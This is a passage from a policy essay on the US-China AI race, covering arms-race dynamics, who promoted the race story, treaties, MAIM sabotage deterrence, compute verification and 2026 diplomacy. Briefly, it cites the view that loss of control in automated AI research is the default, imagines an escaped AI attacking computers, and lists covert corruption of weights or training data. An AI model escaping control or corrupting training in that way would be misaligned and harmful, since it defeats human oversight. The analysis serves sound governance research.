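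The government could bind every American company at once. A draft bill from Anthropic would let the Commerce Department intervene in a model's training or use if the model could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure 50 people. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang have objected that heavy regulation would burden new companies and protect established ones. Trump, who treats America's lead as a reason to keep going, told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

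## Does talk of a race create the race?

American officials who refuse to slow AI down usually give China as the reason. Critics of the lead argument answer that warnings about China help to bring about the race they describe. The critics have in mind a loop with four steps:

1. Americans say that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, and that losing to China would mean permanent subjection.
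2. Chinese leaders hear this, see America restricting their supply of chips, and conclude that America means to dominate them.
3. They put more money, secrecy and state direction into AI.
4. Americans take this as proof that China was racing all along, and push harder.

Two governments can end up in a race even if neither wants domination. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes others feel threatened, so they arm too.

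The warnings in the first step are easy to find. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, authoritarian regimes shape the rules for AI, and the best models "enable automated repression at scale". A Chinese official might find the good scenario just as alarming, since every leading lab in it is American and China stays years behind. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is obviously racing to superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

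The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races of this kind in the first half of the 20th century. In a simplified version, let *x* be American effort and *y* Chinese effort, with

*x* = *a* + *my* and *y* = *b* + *nx*.

Here *a* and *b* are what each country would do for its own reasons, and *m* and *n* are how strongly each responds to the other. If exaggerated warnings raise *a* by 10, Chinese effort rises by

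10*n* / (1 − *mn*),

provided that *mn* is less than 1. (If it isn't, the two sides escalate until something outside the model stops them.) With *m* and *n* both at 0.5, Chinese effort rises by 6.7 and American effort by 13.3. If *n* is only 0.1, Chinese effort rises by about 1. These figures are invented, but they show that the charge depends mostly on *n*, China's response to what America does. China can have strong reasons of its own to build AI, a large *b*, and still respond to America.

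### The missile gap

The critics' favourite precedent is the "missile gap", which Garrison Lovely compared to today's claims about China. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies projected as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. America kept building even after satellite photographs showed that the gap did not exist, and had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

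In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that America had the stronger nuclear force. A year later Nikita Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than America did, and America's earlier false belief in a missile gap had helped to cause that buildup.

But Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The Soviet military also wanted missiles for its own reasons, so it would have built many of them even if no American had ever mentioned a gap.

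The comparison with AI is also loose in an important way. American hawks were wrong about how many missiles existed, a mistake that satellite photographs could correct. Today's hawks mostly agree that America is ahead, so if they are wrong, it is about what China's leaders intend, which photographs can't show.

### Securitisation

According to a theory in political science, an issue is "securitised" when someone with authority declares it a threat to a group's existence and the audience agrees. Measures that people would normally reject then become acceptable. In this theory, the threat can be real, but its size doesn't by itself decide how people treat it. For example, cars kill over ten times as many Americans every year as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did, but only the attacks led to wars and mass surveillance.

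Nathan Sears applied this to dangers facing all of humanity in his 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto. He compared ten cases, including atomic weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming and AI. In each, some people said humanity was in danger and called for restraint by everyone, while others said the nation was in danger and called for strength. Sears found that the great powers tended to fail to address the danger when the concern for the nation won out. They did better on the ozone hole, and partly succeeded with biological weapons and the spread of nuclear ones.

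*Situational Awareness* fits the national version closely. It mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times, and the scenario that worries Aschenbrenner most is a theft of model weights by China or another adversary. Word counts are crude evidence, and he also writes at length about alignment. But the theory reveals a problem with his plan. He needs the government to treat superintelligence as a matter of national survival, or Congress won't pay for The Project. Later he needs the same government to give up part of its lead for safety. Officials who have spent years believing that coming second would mean subjection may find that very hard.

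Sears's cases don't quite prove that the national story causes the failure. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had affordable substitutes and no military value. Many governments doubted that biological weapons were much use in war, and the Soviet Union secretly kept making them after it signed the treaty banning them. Atomic bombs were very useful to the countries that had them. A technology's military value may therefore lead governments both to tell the national story and to refuse restraint. If so, changing the story would help less than Sears's framework suggests, and superintelligence would be among the hardest cases.

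### Who spread the story

Americans began to fear losing an AI race to China when China published its 2030 plan in July 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article is based on *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, one of whom wrote the article. The paper traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation.

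Companies quickly began using talk of a race with China to seek public money and oppose regulation. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Companies that sell AI to the armed forces made a similar case for military spending, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

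At this stage the race was mostly about industry and weapons. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher interviewed by UCLA DataX, began studying the AI safety movement when she noticed that the story of an AI arms race was becoming one about AGI. Transformer describes this change inside the Biden administration, where some officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would let whoever had it first dominate permanently. They privately told Axios reporters that nothing mattered more than stopping China from building AGI first.

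Both American parties have adopted the language of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Biden's statement in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI, and a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked about beating China. The paper argues that this framing has led America to sacrifice regulation at home. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that companies and security officials also cite the race to oppose antitrust and privacy rules.

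Some of the campaigning was quite crude. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that SB 1047, the state's bill on catastrophic harm, would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang published a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Wang was then head of Scale AI, a data company that had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

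The Guardian's *China bogeyman looms large over American firms’ AI doomsday scenario* (2026) examines the role of China in AI companies' warnings. The Chinese news site 观察者网 summarised it the next day in *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026). By the Guardian's account, Amodei is the most outspoken about China, while Altman and Zuckerberg see the contest more in commercial terms. Jensen Huang supports the use of Chinese models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind rarely mentions China in public. Experts told the Guardian that by asking for chip controls and safety agreements together, Anthropic had tied AI safety to an economic contest that governments could have discussed separately.

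### A sales pitch can still be true

This history is good evidence that many people had something to gain from the story, but much weaker evidence that the story is false. Altman's need for money in 2017 is a reason to doubt his word that China had a secret AGI project, but finding out whether it did requires evidence about what China was doing.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is mistaken. Rendall and colleagues also quote his conclusion that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed and promoted it. Who told the story doesn't settle whether it is accurate. His evidence that it is mistaken comes from Chinese plans and spending, which give little sign that superintelligence is Beijing's first goal.

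Almost everyone in this debate can also be accused of self-interest. Nvidia earns more if Americans stop worrying about China, because it can then sell chips there. China's government gains if America slows down alone. Rosen (2026) describes an OpenAI report that found apparent covert operations from China trying to influence American debates about AI and data centres. OpenAI benefits from that finding because it wants to build data centres, but the finding may still be correct.

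Politicians have used the race to justify incompatible policies. Biden's officials used it to restrict chip sales. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, used it to argue for more of them, because he defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Politicians have little reason to check whether the race is real if they can use it to defend either policy.

Some of the sponsors who helped to spread the idea of a race to AGI sincerely feared a catastrophe, and the lead argument gave them a reason to do so. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research centres that shaped Biden's policy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

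### How China reacted

Evidence about China's side of the loop is thinner. Transformer reports one piece of direct testimony, from a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was there when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant pointed out that the White House had begun the plan by announcing a race for global dominance, and said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

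That is how the critics expect the loop to work, with American talk weakening the cautious side in Beijing. But this is a single secondhand remark about an argument inside China, and he didn't say how that argument turned out. Premier Li Qiang called for global cooperation on AI safety that same week, though his speech may have been diplomacy for a foreign audience.

Chinese media notice what Americans say. 观察者网 repeated Trump's slogan about winning AI and Aschenbrenner's claim that the free world's survival is at stake, and called the fear of China an "absurd" story. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quoted Chinese experts who urged America to stop treating AI as a contest with a single winner. Chen writes for the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, and the article was in English, so it is better evidence of what Beijing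 wants foreigners to think than of what Beijing plans.

Chinese companies responded to the calls for a slowdown with suspicion. According to *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026), they regard loss of control as an American problem and dismiss the alarm as hypocrisy. *U.S. "AI Doomsday* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, observed that Amodei's proposals could protect both his industry's commercial advantages and America's lead. Amodei says openly that he wants to keep the lead, so a Chinese reader could reasonably see his plan this way. Even if talk of a race hasn't made China speed up, it has probably made American requests to slow down less believable.

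Several Chinese policies followed American moves, but only the timing supports a connection:

- *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites Bank of China's promise of one trillion yuan for the AI industry. The bank announced it in January 2025, days after Trump presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. A state bank probably needed longer than that to prepare such a programme, so the short gap counts against Stargate as the cause.
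- China's five-year plan of March 2026 said the country would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", whereas the AI+ Initiative of 2025 hadn't mentioned AGI. The wording is cautious, and the Politburo had used the same term in 2023, before most of the American talk about an AGI race.
- In late April 2026 China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins. Zhang (2026) places this among several moves before a summit between Trump and Xi. An American restriction on Chinese electronics-testing laboratories came days after the Chinese decision, so here the order is the reverse of what the loop predicts.

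American policy has a stronger link to China's behavior than American talk does. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adjusted to export controls by building more efficient models and using chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to push harder to make all their own chips. American fear of a Chinese AGI was one reason for the controls, so race talk has probably affected China indirectly, by helping to justify them. So far the result has been a race to make chips, and a country might want its own chips without aiming at superintelligence.

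The last step of the loop, in which America responds by pushing harder, hasn't happened consistently either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. In September 2026, within two weeks of Trump saying that whoever wins AI wins, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

### Would the race have come anyway?

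Supporters of the lead argument reply that this competition would have started without any essay. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The companies want customers, talent and investors, and would want them even if China had no AI industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh largely agrees about the companies. *The three main doctrines* quotes his view that in practice the race to AGI is mainly among firms based in America. But if commerce started that race, talk about China can at most have weakened the rules that might have slowed the companies down.

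China also has its own reasons to compete. Williams (2025) writes that Xi has organised the economy around innovation to secure China's place in world trade and protect the Communist Party from economic shocks. Xi also wants to be ready for American restrictions, but the other two aims would remain even without those restrictions.

American silence wouldn't have hidden the value of AI from China either. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the world's best Go player, Ke Jie, in China. The Chinese government published its AI plan about two months later. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", although officials must have been working on the plan before Ke Jie lost. Chinese leaders later learned more about what AI could do from ChatGPT and Claude Mythos Preview than from any American speech. Aschenbrenner can fairly say that he was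 predicting China's awakening to AI and that the technology would have caused it without him.

Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek all acknowledge China's shortage of chips. For now, this shortage limits how much China could speed up AI development out of fear. A frightened Politburo could order the companies to go faster, but it couldn't quickly supply the chips.

These replies explain why the two countries would compete over AI, but not why either should believe that the loser would be subjugated. Countries competed over electricity and cars for a century without thinking that the first to build them would rule the rest forever. A product demonstration can persuade a government that AI is valuable, but the idea that the first to build it gains permanent power comes from an argument about superintelligence, which Americans have made more loudly than anyone else. That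 idea is also the most likely to make a government cut safety work or consider a preventive attack.

If the argument is correct, staying quiet about it also has a downside, because the public would know less about what its leaders were risking. But American officials could protect model weights and prepare for a Chinese sprint without announcing that the winner will dominate the world. Chinese leaders would still see the chip controls, though, and could draw their own conclusions.

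## Could deterrence or agreement replace a race?

Someone can accept every premise of the lead argument and still oppose a race if another approach would give the same protection at less risk. Two alternatives have had serious attention. Rival governments could threaten to sabotage each other's attempts at superintelligence, or agree on limits and inspect each other's data centres. Aschenbrenner rejected treaties in 2024 for a reason that also weakens the case for threatening sabotage.

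### Why Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to break

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that leaders who don't believe in AGI have no reason to sign a treaty about it. Leaders who believe in it enough to fear it will also see what the winner stands to gain, and he expects them to conclude that a country a few months behind might never catch up. They would be tempted to cheat, and each would suspect the other of cheating already. He thinks "breakout", the arms control term for a sudden sprint past agreed limits, would be too easy for any AI treaty to last, at least in the early period around superintelligence. He adds that climate treaties have a poor record even though climate seems like a much easier problem.

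He compares this with the late Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each. If each side had 10,000 and one secretly built another 500, it would have 5% more and would still face destruction if it attacked. A third country that built a few bombs could not overpower either of them. But if every country had disarmed completely, one with 50 hidden warheads would be the world's only nuclear power. Very deep cuts can therefore be less stable than shallow ones. Rapid technical change is similarly dangerous because a crash programme can make everyone else's permitted weapons obsolete. If a lead of a few months in superintelligence is decisive, an AI treaty is like complete nuclear disarmament.

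Aschenbrenner also cites the arms limits that followed the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty is weaker evidence that countries would cheat secretly, because Japan ended it openly in 1934 by giving the required two years' notice. The notice gave the other navies time to prepare.

Nuclear negotiators measure the danger of breakout in time. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments could notice a sprint and react. Let *b* be the number of months a cheat needs to reach a decisive advantage, *d* the months others need to detect the cheating, and *r* the months they need to respond. Cheating is unattractive if

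*d* + *r* < *b*.

If inspectors need three months to notice a crash programme and governments need two more to act, a treaty can work when *b* is 12 months but not when it is four. Aschenbrenner assumes that *b* is small and that the programme stays secret. His footnote on arms control doesn't consider inspections, which would shorten *d*. Governments could also lengthen *b* by limiting chips or by stopping well before AI can do its own research.

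If one country breaks an agreement to stop, the other can resume work too, which limits what the cheater gains. Suppose both countries stop while America is six months ahead, and China works in secret at full speed for three months before inspectors catch it. China would still be three months behind when America resumed. If America cheated for three months instead, it would be nine months ahead. A treaty would therefore be riskier for China than for America, and China might ask for stricter inspections or more chips in return. But America's lead would shrink if the treaty set the same ceiling for everybody, because China could legally advance until it reached that ceiling.

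Aschenbrenner's plan would also need inspections, because the deal he would offer from a position of strength requires China to give up its superintelligence projects, and someone would have to check that it had.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that each power should expect its rivals to wreck any attempt it makes at AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. About six weeks before the paper appeared, Alexandr Wang had bought an advertisement telling Trump to win "the AI War". All three want America to compete by making chips and drones and using AI widely, but they oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

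Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's project threatens a country even if the rival keeps control of its AI, because the rival could then dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. They think loss of control is "highly likely and the default" in a full-speed run of automated AI research, so a government would have reason to stop even a project whose owners meant no harm. In their account, each government knows that its rivals think this way and expects them to disable its project before it finishes, so it doesn't start.

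They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic measures:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and watch their staff and buildings.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly spoil the training data, the weights or the training process, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
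5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The scheme depends on attack being much easier than defence. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and saboteurs could attack it during construction.

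*Superintelligence Strategy* gives nearly the opposite advice on lab security to Aschenbrenner's, and America can't fully follow both. Aschenbrenner wants security good enough to keep out Chinese intelligence. The paper argues that this is implausible, would take years, and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. It recommends protecting model weights from terrorists but leaving the labs vulnerable to other great powers, because a rival might bomb a project that it couldn't spy on or sabotage by other means.

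MAIM is also a weaker threat than nuclear retaliation. Let *V* be what a country gains if its bid succeeds, *K* what it loses if a rival sabotages the bid, and *m* the chance that the sabotage works. The bid isn't worth making if

*m* > *V* / (*V* + *K*).

A nuclear war would be so destructive that even a small chance of one is enough to deter an attack. If the loss from retaliation is 100 times the gain from attacking, a 1% chance of retaliation just about deters. But a country whose training run fails loses the money and time it put in, and can try again. If winning the AGI race is worth ten times that loss, sabotage has to work at least 91% of the time to deter the country from racing. Any government that believed Aschenbrenner about the prize would value it far more highly than that, so sabotage would have to work even more often.

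Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that there is no tidy technical way to decide what should trigger an attack. AI research becomes automated gradually, unlike a missile launch, which is a single event. They distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research that AI only assists, and they would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody has to guess whether a data centre is running a chatbot or training a superintelligence.

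"Superintelligence Strategy" said in March 2025 that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, already described relations between the AI superpowers. Events since then suggest that outsiders find it hard to tell when a project has crossed the line that would provoke sabotage. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were openly using AI to help build AI, yet there is no well-known case of China damaging an American training run. Beijing may not have believed the companies, or may think the dangerous point is still some way off. Sabotage may also have happened without anyone noticing, since training runs often go wrong by themselves.

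A covert attack may fail to deter a company that mistakes it for a software bug, because the company learns nothing about its rival's willingness to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks because such attacks leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble, but they also say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge.

A government might also hide its project or spread it over many small sites. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, which is fair for a single huge one. They concede that in the far future AI development may need less computing power and be less centralised, and they hope inspections by AI systems would help. Backup copies are a more immediate problem. If a company keeps its model's weights in several places, it loses time and chips when one building is destroyed, but it still has the model.

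Sabotaging a rival's AI project could lead to war. To reduce that risk, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments keep most attacks in cyberspace, agree in advance on the ladder of escalation, build large data centres far from cities, and stop smuggled chips from reaching governments or groups too reckless to deter. It also suggests an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences. These measures would probably reduce misunderstandings, but they wouldn't help much if one side decided that a nearly finished superintelligence was worth defending by force.

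A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects deterrence altogether. It argues that if the first country to build AGI wins everything, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other does. The commentary expects both sides to ignore the risk of extinction because everyone shares that risk but only one country gets the prize. That goes too far, because the country taking the risk is exposed to it too. The commentary also assumes that a country could win the prize, which saboteurs would try to prevent. But it is right that threatening to sabotage a project gives its developers a reason to finish quickly.

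*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says this arrangement may come about by default, and points out that the threat alone could make countries police themselves, which would be the best outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want governments to use it to set up inspections, which would turn deterrence into something close to an arms control agreement.

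### What inspectors would look for

Most proposals for an agreement limit large training runs, because they need a lot of hardware. A run that uses *C* operations on *n* chips, each doing *s* useful operations a second, takes

*C* / (*ns*) seconds.

The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a training run of that size would take 100,000 of them about a month, or 10,000 of them more than nine months. With cooling and other equipment, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts, as much as 12,000 American homes. A government would have trouble hiding a site that large.

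*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, describes how the checks might work. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-proof cameras would watch the chips between visits. A technical body could limit how quickly chips exchange data, since large training runs usually need faster connections than answering users' questions does. Monitors outside the building could measure electricity use, heat and network traffic. If inspectors were still unsure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

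The last rule puts the burden of proof on the owner of the chips, which makes cheating much harder. But if the other methods worked badly, a country that joined the treaty might have to turn off data centres that its banks and hospitals relied on.

Some of this technology is ordinary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible, with less than two years of preparation. Nuclear arms control offers precedents, including the START treaty and the American inspectors who, from 1988, lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it. Data centres already have fences and cameras, but foreign inspectors would need access to the footage or, more likely, their own cameras.

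It is harder to tell what the chips are being used for. Monitors can't easily infer this from electricity use if a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds. The distinction between training a model and running one is also becoming less useful. In much of the later training of current models, the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, so much of the work looks like ordinary use. A company could also run thousands of automated researchers without training anything. The treaty would prevent these researchers from building a very large successor, but they could find ways to make a smaller one just as good.

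Hidden sites are the other difficulty. Split the 10,000 chips among ten buildings, and each draws 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a large office block. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that training spread over many small clusters makes it harder for inspectors to find undeclared sites, and relies on several overlapping kinds of evidence:

- Inspectors compare buildings with their plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, to make sure there are no secret rooms full of chips.
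- Satellites and aircraft look for heat from undeclared data centres.
- Companies that sell specialised data centre equipment reveal who has been buying it.
- Records follow each chip from owner to owner.
- Whistleblowers report what their employers are hiding.

Chip records and whistleblowers can help detect even small, scattered clusters. Records work best for chips that haven't been made yet, but Chinese companies already own smuggled American chips, and Washington doesn't fully know where they are. An agreement would therefore have to begin with a count that both sides believed.

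Some chips sold today have security features that engineers could adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest firmware that would let a chip estimate its location from the time signals take to reach known landmarks, and lock itself if somebody moved it abroad. They also propose AI inspectors, an idea they call speculative. The inspectors would read a lab's code and report only whether the lab had broken the rules, so a country could prove its compliance without revealing its secrets.

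Cameras, satellites, fences and experienced nuclear inspectors already exist, but there is no international inspectorate for AI, no agreed count of chips, no proven way for a suspicious rival to confirm what a large data centre is computing, and no AI inspector that both governments trust. Nobody knows how to inspect for new algorithms either. Aschenbrenner thought an insider could explain a lab's key algorithms in an hour-long call, and better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power a cheater needs. A limit that was safe in 2026 might have to be ten times lower a few years later. Otherwise the 10,000 chips in the example could do in one month what once took them nine.

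### What governments have agreed so far

The diplomacy of 2026 does not limit anyone's AI. At Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of superintelligence and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details and reported no major breakthroughs. It quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make stability between the countries depend less on the two presidents.

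The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI, and that either side could use the channel to warn the other about a serious incident, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met again, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

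A channel like this could still matter a great deal if an AI escaped and began attacking computers in both countries, because each government might otherwise blame the other. But it works only if somebody answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore argues that Washington and Beijing should get into the habit of talking before they need to.

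Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and neither can see inside the other's command systems. The pledge also doesn't restrict how capable AI may become. In the interview where he described it, Bessent said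 that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which is binding law. Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, have to test them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. But the act doesn't limit how capable the models can be, and it exempts AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes.

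In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but his support doesn't commit any government to it. If such an agency needed a binding Security Council resolution, either America or China could veto it.

Amodei said in February 2026 that he could support a slowdown by America and China if each could verify that the other was keeping to it. This was a large change from a month earlier, when he had called slowing down fundamentally impossible, but it committed nobody to a slowdown. In the second pacing essay, he welcomed the incident channel and asked America to keep its export controls while it negotiated. China might accept that combination if it feared an accident enough, but it would be agreeing to slow down while America tried to keep it permanently behind.

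### What each option has to assume

Every option depends on guesses about what China wants, what each country can see, and how fast AI moves.

| | China's aims | Detection | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | China will race whatever America does, but won't attack as it falls behind | America knows how far behind China is and keeps its own work secret | The lead lasts longer than the remaining safety work |
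| Deterrence | China fears losing control or being dominated, and will act on that fear without starting a war | Each side can find and damage a dangerous project | Sabotage comes before the project finishes |
| Agreement | China prefers restraint by both sides to a race | Inspectors can catch cheating | A cheat needs longer to finish than others need to notice and respond |

The public evidence on Chinese aims favours an agreement over a race, since Beijing doesn't seem to have made superintelligence its first goal. But a government that doubts superintelligence is coming has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, or to threaten sabotage. Its leaders might take the idea seriously only after a frightening leap in capability, when the temptation to break out of an agreement would be strongest. This is the best version of Aschenbrenner's case against treaties, but it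 is also a reason to negotiate early, while Beijing still thinks it would lose little by giving up superintelligence.

Rapid progress is bad for all three. If AI can go from human level to far beyond it in a few months, inspectors and saboteurs have very little time to act, and so does a country that is four to eight months ahead and hopes to pause. Aschenbrenner argues that the speed of an intelligence explosion makes a treaty hopeless, but at that speed his own plan would work only with a lead of about two years, which America doesn't have. An agreement has the advantage that it could limit the speed itself. If both countries kept people involved in building each new generation of AI, a cheater would start from a slower and less automated base, so *b* would be longer.

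Secrecy is harder to reconcile with deterrence or a treaty. Locking down the labs helps America keep a lead, but makes it harder for China's inspectors and spies to reassure their government that America isn't about to break out. Because inspectors could themselves be spies, the draft treaty would give foreigners less physical access to the most sensitive sites and rely more on instruments there, which is sensible if the instruments work.

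The options can also be used in sequence. Aschenbrenner would use a lead to obtain a nonproliferation deal, and Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Lifland would try for a deal first and race only if that failed. All three plans would eventually need a way to check how other countries are using their chips. Monitoring data centre gates is one of the easier checks, but even that could take up to two years to prepare. Aschenbrenner now expects superintelligence in 2028.
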